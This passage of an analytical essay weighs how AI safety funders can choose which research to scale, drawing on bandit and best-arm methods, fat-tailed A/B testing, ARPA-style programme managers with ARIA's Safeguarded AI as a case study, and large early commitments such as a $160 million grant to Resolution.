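Low regret matters in a clinical trial, where every patient given the worse drug is a loss. But a funder who spends $24 million on exploratory grants before committing several hundred million cares mostly about whether the final choice is right. This is the problem of best-arm identification, in which only the quality of the final choice counts.

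Thompson sampling is poorly suited to choosing which option to scale. Kasy and Sautmann (2021) explain in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice* that the method soon gives almost every try to the leading option, so the chooser learns little more about the others. As the number of tries grows, the chance of a wrong final choice falls much more slowly than it would if the chooser split the tries equally. In the lecture *Experiments for policy choice*, Kasy (2026) says that a good rule for this problem still shifts effort towards the better options, but by less than a bandit rule such as Thompson sampling would.

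Some exploratory grants do a lot of good in themselves. A pilot course that trains fifty researchers is useful even if the funder never expands it, so a funder comparing such courses should give some weight to the trial's direct benefits. For most technical research at this stage, those benefits are tiny compared with the benefits of choosing the right projects to scale.

### Halving the field

Sequential halving is a simple rule for best-arm identification. The funder divides the budget equally among several rounds, splits each round's money equally among the surviving candidates, and drops the worse half after each round. With eight candidates and $24 million, it works like this:

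| Round | Candidates | Grant to each | Cost of the round | Total each has received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $1M | $8M | $1M |
| 2 | 4 | $2M | $8M | $3M |
| 3 | 2 | $4M | $8M | $7M |

An equal split would give every candidate $3 million. Halving gives the last two candidates $7 million each for the same total cost, so the funder compares them with more than twice as much evidence.

How much this helps depends on the candidates. Suppose each trial's score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point after $1 million of testing, and that error shrinks with the square root of the money spent. If the best candidate is truly one point ahead of the runner-up and three points ahead of the other six, an equal split of $3 million each picks the wrong one about 11 percent of the time. Halving brings this below 4 percent, as long as the funder ranks candidates on all their results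 so far. The saving comes from not spending $3 million each on six candidates that $1 million would have ruled out.

If the best candidate is instead one point ahead of seven equally good rivals, an equal split finds it 63 percent of the time. Halving finds it about 66 percent of the time, even if the funder ignores results from earlier rounds. The gain is small because the funder drops the best candidate 18 percent of the time in the first round, when the evidence is weakest and comes from only a $1 million trial.

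### Exploration sampling

Kasy and Sautmann's own rule, exploration sampling, reduces the share of the leader without dropping anyone for good. If p is the current probability that an option is the best, its share of the next round is proportional to

p × (1 − p)

With the probabilities used above (0.90, 0.08 and 0.02), the shares are about 49, 40 and 11 percent. The rule never gives any option more than half the money, and most of what it takes from the leader goes to the runner-up, because comparing those two is most likely to change the choice.

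They tested the rule in simulations based on three published experiments in development economics, each with about 1,000 to 2,200 participants. The table shows how often each method picked the best option.

| True differences between the options | Equal split | Exploration sampling, 2 rounds | Exploration sampling, 10 rounds | Thompson sampling, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 93.3% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
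| Two clear leaders, close together | 74.7% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 80.1% |
| Several good options, close together | 52.6% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.9% |

Thompson sampling did better than an equal split here, despite its weakness in the very long run, and exploration sampling did slightly better still. In every row, two rounds gave more than half of the gain from ten, so a funder who looks at the results once and reallocates the rest of the money gets most of the benefit. Every method made many mistakes in the third row, but they did little harm because the best options were nearly equal. The average loss was less than one percentage point of success under all three methods.

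Kasy and Sautmann also used the rule in India with Precision Agriculture for Development, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone. The nonprofit wanted to know which of six ways of calling rice farmers would get the most of them to answer five questions. Starting in June 2019, it called 10,000 numbers in 17 rounds, usually two days apart. Calls at 10 am, with a text message an hour before, did best. The rule assigned 3,931 calls to this method, and 19.3 percent of them succeeded. The least successful method, an evening call without a text, got 366 calls, of which about 14.5 percent succeeded. The overall success rate was 18.04 percent, compared with an estimated 17.15 percent if the calls had been split equally.

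The Indian trial shows that an organisation can run such a rule in practice. It is weaker evidence that the rule leads to better final choices, because nobody ran an equal split alongside it. Even after 10,000 calls with quick, unambiguous results, the probability that the winner was the best method was only about 75 percent.

Kasy and Sautmann supported exploration sampling with a theorem that the expected loss from a wrong choice shrinks at the best possible rate when half the tries go to the best option. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, showed that this part of the theorem is false. For some sets of options, no method can reach the claimed rate, and the gap can widen as the number of options grows. They proved a replacement for a different objective, which weights each possible loss by the funder's beliefs at the end of the experiment. The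 simulations don't depend on the theorem, so they are now the main evidence for exploration sampling.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

These rules start from a fixed list of candidates, but a funder also has to decide how long the list should be. The same $24 million could fund eight trials at $3 million each or eighty at $300,000. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied this choice for A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product, in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*. They found that many small tests beat a few large ones when a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, but that a few large tests are better when the best ideas are only moderately better than the others.

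*A/B Testing*, an earlier draft by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), explains where the dividing line falls. Suppose that, for large x, the chance that an idea is worth more than x is proportional to x^−α. A small α means a fat tail. Doubling x divides the chance by 4 when α = 2 and by 32 when α = 5.

Now suppose the firm adopts only ideas whose results are several standard errors above zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the size of the test, n, so a bigger test picks up smaller successes. Adding up the value of all the successes that a test can detect gives, roughly,

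value of a small test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

If α is 2, the value of a test grows with the square root of n. A firm that splits one test's budget among four ideas gets half as much value from each, so the total doubles. If α is 5, the value grows with n², so each of the four tests is worth a sixteenth as much and the total falls to a quarter. At α = 3, splitting the budget doesn't change the total. The formula applies to small tests of ideas that would do harm on average, which the firm rejects unless it gets a favorable test result.

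The earlier example, in which a weak trial was worth nothing, is a thin-tailed case. B could never be worth more than 25, so a slightly encouraging result could not raise its mean above A's. If B had even a small chance of being worth thousands, a crude trial could be valuable, as long as such a large success showed clearly in the results.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail from 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. They put α between 1 and 2, which makes the tail extremely fat. Bing's average test had about 20 million users, and they concluded that Bing should run more tests with fewer users in each, including tests of ideas that engineers would normally screen out. They warned against applying the estimate to newer products or to fields such as anti-poverty programmes.

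Safety funders have no comparable record of 1,500 interventions with measured effects. Many suspect that the tail is fat, which is the usual argument for hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures to get a few enormous successes. But even with a fat tail, eighty small grants are not automatically better than eight larger ones, because the model leaves out the fixed cost of each test, such as the grantmaker's time, and because a small trial may not reveal a huge success. A technique for controlling AI systems far more capable than today's might look unremarkable after $300,000 of work, and a funder running eighty small trials would drop it.

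### How well safety grants fit the assumptions

Speed is the most obvious difference. The Indian trial took just over a month. If each round of safety grants lasts a year, three rounds of halving take three years, while eight parallel grants of $3 million could all produce results after one. In the first example of A and B, the gain from even a free trial disappeared if waiting for the result reduced the final benefit by a fifth. Burtini and colleagues noted in 2015 that there was little research on how most bandit rules perform under long delays. Kasy and Sautmann's two-round results suggest that a reasonable compromise is to test everything briefly in parallel, reallocate once, and then choose.

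The value of an intervention may also change while the funder is testing it. An auditing method that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, and one that failed may start to work. Bandit researchers deal with this by giving old results less weight, but as Burtini and colleagues point out, the funder then has to know how fast to discount them. Suppose a result loses half its weight each year. After three annual rounds of halving, the $7 million spent on a finalist counts for $5.25 million of fresh evidence, because the first grant has lost three quarters of its weight and the second has lost half. The six eliminated candidates are a bigger problem, since nobody is checking whether they have improved. A funder can set aside a fixed share of each round to retest them, but this slows progress on the leaders.

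Safety interventions are often related, too. Three auditing tools may all depend on the same idea about how to read a model's internal workings, so a failure of one is bad news for the others. Weitzman suspected that, other things being equal, it would be better to test an option that is closely related to others, but he found no simple rule for doing so. His index can go badly wrong here. Suppose intervention C uses the same idea as B. It is worth 40 if the idea is right and nothing if it is wrong, and its trial costs 5. C's index is 23.3 and B's is 21.7, so a funder who follows the rule tests C first. The expected outcome is

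0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 14

But B's trial answers the same question and costs only 1. A funder who runs it first, then scales up C if the idea is right or A if it is wrong, can expect 18.

Any such rule also needs results on a common scale, and safety interventions as a whole don't have one. A funder could limit the rule to similar candidates, such as competing methods for detecting deception, and compare the broader categories by judgement. Even then, each grant might produce only a handful of results, whereas each estimate in India drew on hundreds of calls. Grantees, unlike slot machines, may also change their behaviour to suit the funder's strategy.

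### Automated research

Some of these problems are smaller when AI systems do the research. An experiment may take only hours, the system can try dozens of ideas, and the same test scores them all. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a bandit-like rule to decide which research plans an AI agent should pursue. One agent writes and revises plans, another carries them out, and both draw on the same budget of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes).

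The rule chooses among branches of related plans. A branch's chance of selection is proportional to its average score so far, raised to a power that rises as the budget runs down. At the start the power is 1, so a branch that scores 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.4. When half the budget is left the power is 2 and the branch is four times as likely to be chosen, and when a tenth is left the power is 10 and it is about a thousand times as likely. Yu and colleagues describe two related systems. AlphaLab takes account of how many experiments remain when planning new ones, and AdaptiveSearch keeps refining its best result until progress stalls, then switches once to exploring several branches.

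Yu and colleagues mainly compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, which works on a single line of research and keeps only the changes that help. Both used GPT-5 and had 1.5 million tokens per task. On twelve tasks that involved rediscovering known findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 and AutoResearch 0.702, and PrimeScientist made about half as many attempts (13.3 against 27.0). Most of these results come from a single run per task, and leaving out one task shrinks the lead from 10.3 to 3.7 percent. On six software tasks, each run three times with a smaller model, the average scores were practically equal, at 0.4363 for PrimeScientist and 0.4359 for AutoResearch, and PrimeScientist made 21.6 attempts against 28.4.

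The evidence that PrimeScientist reaches similar results in fewer attempts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reaches better results. Fewer attempts don't necessarily use fewer tokens, because planning also uses some of the token budget. They do save money when each attempt also needs expensive computing, such as training a large model.

A separate comparison changes only the allocation rule. In single runs on eight tasks, PrimeScientist's rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the highest-scoring branch, 0.551 for a standard search rule with a bonus for neglected branches, and 0.546 for choosing at random. In repeated runs on six tasks with the smaller model, the adaptive rule averaged 0.537 and random choice 0.502. Holding the power fixed at 3 gave 0.452, worse than random, which suggests that two or three runs per task leave a lot of noise.

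A funder could use a rule like this inside a single grant for automated safety research, such as the $5 million first stage of Hobbhahn's ladder, and still decide separately whether to expand the grant. The research agent would have the fast feedback and many attempts that the rule needs. But the twelve tasks on rediscovering AI findings came with reference answers, which the evaluator used to score each attempt. In new safety research nobody has the answers yet, so the rule would direct effort towards whatever scores well on the chosen proxy measure.

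## The case for leaving the decisions to a programme manager

Supporters of a third approach would let a programme manager decide where the money goes. A funding rule can only respond to the results it counts, but a manager who talks to the researchers every month may notice that a project is scoring well on a poor measure long before the score changes. The best-known managers of this kind work at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its imitators, and a British agency has run an AI safety programme on similar lines since 2024.

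### How the ARPA model works

The US Department of Defense founded the agency in 1958, under the name ARPA, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) put the agency's staff at about 100 programme managers and its research budget at $3 billion a year, or about $30 million per manager. This is fairly close to the $23 million per grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. The US government later set up similar agencies for homeland security, intelligence (IARPA) and energy (ARPA-E).

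Azoulay and colleagues identify four features that DARPA and ARPA-E share. Each agency is largely independent of the rest of its department and can hire quickly, outside civil service rules. Its managers design their own programmes around a technical problem. They choose the projects and manage each one against technical milestones and deadlines. The managers come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government, and typically serve a single term of three to five years.

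ARPA-E, which calls its programme managers programme directors, starts a programme by setting targets. BEEST, a 2010 programme, sought electric car batteries that cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when existing ones cost $800 to $1,200. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes how the agency then chooses projects. Applicants send in a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to submit a full proposal. About three outside experts score each proposal and comment on it, and the applicants can reply. The manager then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

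After funding a project, ARPA-E reviews its milestones every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) explains that managers have both the authority and a legal duty to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

How strictly an agency uses milestones depends on who runs it. In the 1990s DARPA gave its researchers a lot of freedom. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, used go/no-go milestones more and ended projects that missed them. The share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half in the same period. So the ARPA model allows the strict gates that supporters of staged funding want, but it doesn't require them.

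### What a manager may know

Defenders of the model argue that a good decision uses information that no formula includes. Goldstein and Kearney, who interviewed nine current and former ARPA-E technical staff, give some ordinary examples. A manager may know that one reviewer gives everyone low marks, or that another is judging work far from their own field. Several managers said they ignored the scores and read the comments instead.

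A manager also sees the whole programme. The typical reviewer in Goldstein and Kearney's data assessed only six proposals, and so had little idea which of them would duplicate work that ARPA-E was already likely to fund. Suppose two proposals rely on the same idea, which has a 30 percent chance of working, and a third relies on an unrelated idea with a 20 percent chance. A funder who can afford two projects and ranks them by their individual chances will pick the first two, and will have a 30 percent chance of at least one success. Replacing the second with the third raises this to

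1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 percent

A formula could allow for this, but somebody would have to specify which proposals share an idea. With a few dozen proposals and no record of earlier trials, they would have to rely on judgement.

Short terms are supposed to make managers bolder, because they have no long career at the agency to protect. They also mean that managers get little feedback on their choices. The ARPA-E projects that Goldstein and Kearney studied lasted 2.7 years on average, so a manager who serves for three years and must first design a programme will often leave before its projects end, and long before anyone knows whether the technology mattered.

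The model also depends heavily on who gets the job. The National Academies found that ARPA-E recruited managers mainly by word of mouth, and that 29 of the 32 it examined were men. The committee couldn't tell whether the imbalance reflected the pool of qualified people or a fault in recruitment. Defenders of peer review value it partly because a panel is harder to corrupt or pressure politically than one official. A safety funder has reason to take that concern seriously because most people in the field know one another.

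### Projects that the reviewers would have turned down

ARPA-E collects outside reviews but lets its managers overrule them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the managers' choices with those the scores alone would have produced. Their data covered 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015 to programmes with a specific technical focus. Reviewers had scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential impact, scientific merit, team and management plan. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the proposals.

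To see how often managers departed from the scores, Goldstein and Kearney looked at 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million. They ranked the proposals within each programme and called a funded project "promoted" if it would have missed out had ARPA-E selected the same number of proposals by score alone. In BEEST, for example, ARPA-E selected 9 of 74 proposals, so a funded project counted as promoted if it ranked tenth or lower. When proposals were ranked by average score, 55 percent of the projects were promoted, compared with 52 percent by lowest score and 47 percent by highest.

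The scores were still somewhat related to the choices. If they had been unrelated, about 69 percent of the selected projects would have been below the line. Each extra point of average score was associated with a 19-percentage-point rise in the chance of selection, compared with 47 percentage points if ARPA-E had taken the highest averages.

Managers also tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 2, 3.5 and 5 was about 14 percentage points more likely to get funding than one with scores of 3, 3.5 and 4, which has the same average. This result weakened when they dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. They found stronger evidence that a high score from at least one reviewer helped a proposal and that a low score from another did little harm. The managers seem to have given more weight to strong support than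 to objections, which is sensible for an agency that expects a few successes to make up for many failures.

Proposals that reviewers described as "creative" also did better than others with the same average score. A careful reader might be wary of this result on statistical grounds alone, since Goldstein and Kearney tried 15 words and only about 2 percent of reviews contained "creative".

The next table compares the early results of promoted projects, using the average score, with those of other funded projects. The differences are adjusted for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the programme. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

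| Result by the end of the study | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement, such as private investment or a product | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |
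| All three | 8% | −1.6 | −16 to +13 |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that promoted projects did equally well on average, but the ranges are wide enough to allow for a substantial difference in either direction. When they defined promotion by the lowest score instead, promoted projects were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application.

Even if the two groups did perform equally, that wouldn't show that the managers chose well, because managers picked the projects in both groups. The managers may have spotted the good proposals among those with low scores. Or the scores may be poor predictors of which projects will publish and patent, in which case a lottery might have done as well. We don't know how the high-scoring proposals that the managers rejected would have performed, and no one assigned funding at random to find out.

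Papers, patents and early investment are also far from ARPA-E's purpose of transforming the American energy system, which Goldstein and Kearney expect to take decades. Azoulay and colleagues add that when an agency is looking for one-in-a-thousand ideas, decisions about its budget have to be made before anyone can measure how often it finds them.

### What managers do after the award

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how managers treated projects already under way. It described the power to abandon, shrink or extend a project as a set of real options. Managers changed projects often, especially their timelines, and the changes were more closely tied to poor performance than to strong performance.

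On average, the 165 projects in the selection study were planned to run for 2.2 years on $2.14 million. They ended up running for 2.7 years on $2.38 million, which is six months longer and about 11 percent more money. Ending a project early was much rarer. By early 2014 ARPA-E had terminated 18 of the 362 projects it had funded, or 5 percent, according to its acting director in Physics Today's *ARPA-E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*. Some of the others still had years to run, so the eventual share may have been higher.

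This record fits Adner and Levinthal's warning that research projects are hard to abandon, but it also fits the more favourable view that managers rescue projects a strict gate would have ended. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut. This would be expected if managers cut the weak projects, but the cuts could also have disrupted the work, and again nobody assigned them at random.

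For a funder who wants to find interventions to scale, the weaker response to good results matters more. The study is some evidence that active managers limit losses, but much weaker evidence that they recognise a successful project and give it more money.

The National Academies committee drew on much of the same data. About 5 percent of 10,227 concept papers led to an award. Selected proposals had an average score of 3.7, and the rest averaged 3.3. The committee considered the managers' authority one of ARPA-E's three defining strengths, along with the leadership of its director and the active management of projects. But it cautioned that an agency could fail with all three or succeed without them, and that six years of data was too little for firm conclusions. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports that the committee also wanted ARPA-E to develop better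 measures of progress and to collect the lessons of every project, including those it had terminated.

These studies are less independent than they look. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies committee, and Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants. Kearney is also an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies. The quantitative case for the ARPA model comes largely from one group studying one agency's early years, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

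A manager's authority also lasts only as long as their superiors allow it. From May to September 2017, the Energy Department reviewed its funding for companies and universities, including funding through ARPA-E, and the review caused staffing and investment problems for projects, according to SEJ's *Energy Department Review Led To Delays At Green Projects*.

### A tournament with a clear winner

IARPA once designed a programme so well that choosing between the teams took little judgement. In 2011 it began a tournament to find better ways of forecasting world events. Five research teams recruited thousands of people and asked them for probabilities on questions such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. Every day, each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator. The baseline was the simple average of forecasts from a control group that answered the same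 questions.

The official measure was the Brier score, as *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) explains. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A team that gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and the lowest total wins. Exaggeration doesn't help. If an event really has a 70 percent chance, a team that forecasts p can expect a score of

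0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

This is lowest when p is 0.7, where it comes to 0.21. Claiming to be certain raises it to 0.30.

After two years, the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, was well ahead of the other four teams. IARPA stopped funding the others and kept the Good Judgment Project for the remaining two years. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that the whole tournament covered 500 questions and more than a million forecasts. The project's best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. That figure means little alone, since many questions about world events have a fairly obvious answer. The project also beat the control group on the same questions, which is more informative.

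The tournament distinguished better teams from worse ones because they all did the same task, the score measured nearly what IARPA wanted, and many results came in quickly. Suppose one team is truly better than another by 0.03 points per question, and the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 200 independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2/√200, or about 0.014, and the worse team comes out ahead only about 2 percent of the time. Over ten questions, the standard error is about 0.063, and the worse team comes out ahead almost a third of the time.

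Few research programmes have these advantages. BEEST gave every team the same cost and performance targets, but one team worked on new anodes, another on manufacturing and another on batteries without lithium. A team could miss the targets and still have the most promising idea. In AI safety, the candidate interventions may not share a target, and the harm they aim to prevent may be years away. The tournament could only use questions whose answers would soon be known, so the result doesn't show which team was best at forecasting twenty years ahead.

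IARPA's staff used most of their judgement before the contest started, when they chose the score, the control group and the kind of question. They also funded five teams for two years before choosing one. A safety funder short of grantmakers might find this a good trade where a common test exists, because the later decisions become easy.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has applied the ARPA model to AI safety. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a programme director with wide freedom to reshape it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether another system's actions were safe before allowing them. People and AI would work together to write a mathematical model of the setting, such as a power grid, and a precise statement of what counts as harm.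 AI would then search for a proof that the probability of harm stayed below an agreed limit, and a much simpler program would check the proof.

Dalrymple divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications, each with its own stages. By late 2026 ARIA had changed most of the plan.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What ARIA did by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | Fund theory first, then the software that uses it | Continued the work and added £18M |
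| Machine learning | Pay up to five teams to write proposals, then give one organisation £18M | Cancelled the award before choosing a winner |
| Applications in physical systems | Start with small projects, then choose two to four in July 2026 | Let the first projects finish and dropped the second stage |
| Cybersecurity | No separate programme | Funded eight projects with £22M |

The machine learning award was the largest, at nearly a third of the budget. In the first stage, teams had three and a half months to develop full proposals. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the second stage, was also open to other applicants. It required each applicant to name measures of progress, test off-the-shelf tools on them as a baseline, and predict how the measures would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. The deadline was 1 October 2025.

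ARIA never made the award, a decision Dalrymple describes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that they would more likely than not choose no one. He expected mainstream AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, whether or not ARIA paid a special team to develop them. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping at once. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

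This is a very favourable example for the model. If the decision had rested only on comparing the applicants, the strongest might have received £18 million. Dalrymple asked whether even the strongest was still worth funding. His answer depended on AI progress elsewhere, which milestones in a grant agreement would have covered only if someone had thought to include it. Stopping before the award also avoided the difficulty of closing a new organisation later. The main losses were the first-stage grants and the work applicants had done on proposals of up to 50 pages.

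It is harder to say whether the decision was right. Dalrymple's evidence was that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and that measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. METR's measurements mostly concern software tasks, while the award also covered modelling complicated physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for proposals, cites a 2025 test in which off-the-shelf models wrote code and proved it correct in 82 percent of tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. These results support his forecast for software, but they are weaker evidence for physical systems such as power grids. Since ARIA funded no team, nobody can compare what a team would have achieved with what the mainstream models did.

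The applications work had a larger first stage. ARIA funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In the second stage, ARIA planned to choose two to four areas and build a working product in each, but it dropped that stage. It let the nine projects run to completion and said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. ARIA explains on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the plan had assumed developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available, and that rapid progress had proved this false. A demonstration of a safer way to offer AI in physical systems had therefore lost much of its purpose.

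The nine projects may have produced useful models and research, but ARIA's main decision didn't depend on which of them did best, so as exploratory grants they had little value for the choice they were meant to inform. Funding them wasn't necessarily a mistake, since ARIA couldn't have known in advance that the choice would disappear. In a field where the question changes within a year or two, a trial can lose its value for a decision while it is still running, as happened here.

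By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become a technical adviser. Ammann's second reason for the new direction, given in *Safeguarded AI*, is that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would aim to make society more resilient instead. She moved the £18 million to the tools and made cybersecurity the first application. She hopes the tools will let large groups of AI agents prove that software is correct.

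Feedback comes much faster in the cybersecurity projects than in the original plan. Each team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it has certain security properties. An independent team then spends a week trying to break it. In the eighth week, the builders study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. A project that started in September 2026 can go through about eight of these cycles in the 15 months to November 2027.

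The attacks give the manager evidence that the builders don't control. The manager can't rank the projects by the results alone, though, because each team has its own target and may change it every cycle. A team whose simple component survives an attack may be less capable than one whose operating system fails. ARIA's staff will have to judge how hard each target was, and they could get a direct comparison by occasionally giving every team the same one.

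Critics could also read the programme's history less kindly. Adner and Levinthal warned that a team can always find a more promising direction when its first one stalls, and a programme manager can do the same with a whole programme. Safeguarded AI has kept its name, budget and 2027 end date while changing much of what it set out to demonstrate. ARIA has explained each change publicly, which helps, but it would have helped more if the 2024 plan had named a level of general AI capability at which the machine learning award would no longer be worth making. Dalrymple could still have overruled that threshold, but outsiders would have had something to check his judgement against.

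## The case for committing large sums early

A funder may do better to skip the trial, pick a strong team and give it enough money to grow if the field can change before a trial ends, as happened with ARIA. Coefficient Giving now wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

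### Time, hiring and grantmakers' hours

Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving values money they receive today more than money they receive in two years. It thinks most of its grants would be worth making even if transformative AI came later. It also expects new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use the extra money well when that money arrives.

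Hiring is harder when a grant may stop, because a researcher with a secure job at a university or an AI company will want to know that the new post will still exist in a year. If that risk keeps good people away, the trial changes the project it is testing. Suppose that intervention B in the earlier example would be worth 25 with a secure budget but only 20 with a gate, because the team is weaker. The trial's value would then fall from 2.48 units to 1.28. Some evidence from other sciences suggests that long, secure funding leads to more original work, though a funder can offer security without making the grant very large.

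Small grants also use up grantmakers' scarce time. If investigating a grant of any size takes one person a month, a $100,000 exploratory grant takes up time in which the average grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could have granted about $1.9 million. Funders can also make large grants quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

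In practice, Coefficient Giving often makes its largest grants to teams it already knows. It gave Redwood Research $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), and its staff recommended the larger sum in 2026. Epoch AI's latest grant is more than double the support it received over the previous four years. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. Its policy is therefore closer to staged funding than it first appears, though it relies on a team's record and its own judgement instead of a test agreed beforehand.

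### Betting on a few large successes

Coefficient Giving has defended hits-based giving since 2016. A funder who takes this approach cares about expected value, so a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Coefficient Giving is willing to back work that is over 90 percent likely to fail.

Coefficient Giving would rather back a capable leader with few conditions than insist on strong evidence first. Good evidence usually takes a long, well-funded effort to produce, so a funder who requires it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored. Some work, such as influencing policy, is also hard to test in a way that predicts later success.

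The A-and-B example shows when this reasoning makes a trial pointless. Suppose B is worth 250 if its idea is right, instead of 25. Its mean value is now

0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 2 = 76.4

so the funder picks B over A without a trial. If B fails the trial, the probability that the idea is right drops to about 0.10, but B is still worth 26 on average and A only 10. The funder would back B either way, so the trial is worth nothing. With these error rates, that happens whenever a success is worth more than about 85.

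But a safety funder rarely chooses between one long shot and one safe bet. Suppose the alternative is C, another long shot with the same odds and payoffs as B. If B passes its trial, its mean value rises to about 159. If it fails, the funder can switch to C, which is still worth 76.4. The expected outcome is

0.38 × 158.6 + 0.62 × 76.4 = 107.6

which is 41 percent better than choosing without a trial. Hits-based giving is a good argument for tolerating failure, but it doesn't show that a funder should skip the test. The fat-tails result even favoured many small tests, provided that a huge success stands out in a small one. Supporters of early commitment have to argue that it won't, or that the answer will come too late.

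The historical evidence doesn't help much. Coefficient Giving's examples of successful bets include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill. People remember these bets because they worked. The proposal *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study to count the successes. A funder needs a count of both successes and failures to know whether its successes make up for the money spent on its failures.

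### What the Resolution grant depends on

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that was only a few months old. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that the alignment researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute were joining Timaeus, a small research group, to form the nonprofit, then called Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads it.

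Resolution wants to find methods that would give people good reason to trust a superintelligent AI before anyone trains it. It describes its research as a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail". It relies heavily on AI systems to speed up the work, and hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

The $160 million grant guarantees Resolution a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on both hiring success and computing needs. Resolution says that six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant, and that Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

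Both conditions test whether Resolution can spend the money, not whether its research works. Good researchers might be more willing to join a promising project, so hiring gives some indirect evidence, but probably not much. Suppose Resolution has an 80 percent chance of hiring enough people if its ideas are right and a 70 percent chance if they are wrong. Successful hiring then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, below the minimum of 1.24 that the funder needed to change its choice in the first example of A and B. A growing need for computing might be better evidence if AI systems were using it to produce useful proofs, but a failing project can use just as many processors.

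These conditions are defensible because they keep $52 million from going to a team that can't use it, and because theoretical research may not produce a clear result in a year. The people also have a track record, since Irving's former team ran a £30 million research programme and Timaeus had been publishing for more than two years. Still, Resolution starts with $108 million, an amount Hobbhahn's ladder reaches only in its third grant, after two tests of the research.

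A test may come later, because Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several funders once it has succeeded with partly automated research. Its announcement doesn't define success, but if Resolution and Coefficient Giving agreed on a definition now, the $160 million would work as a very large first stage.

### The $143,000 that started Timaeus

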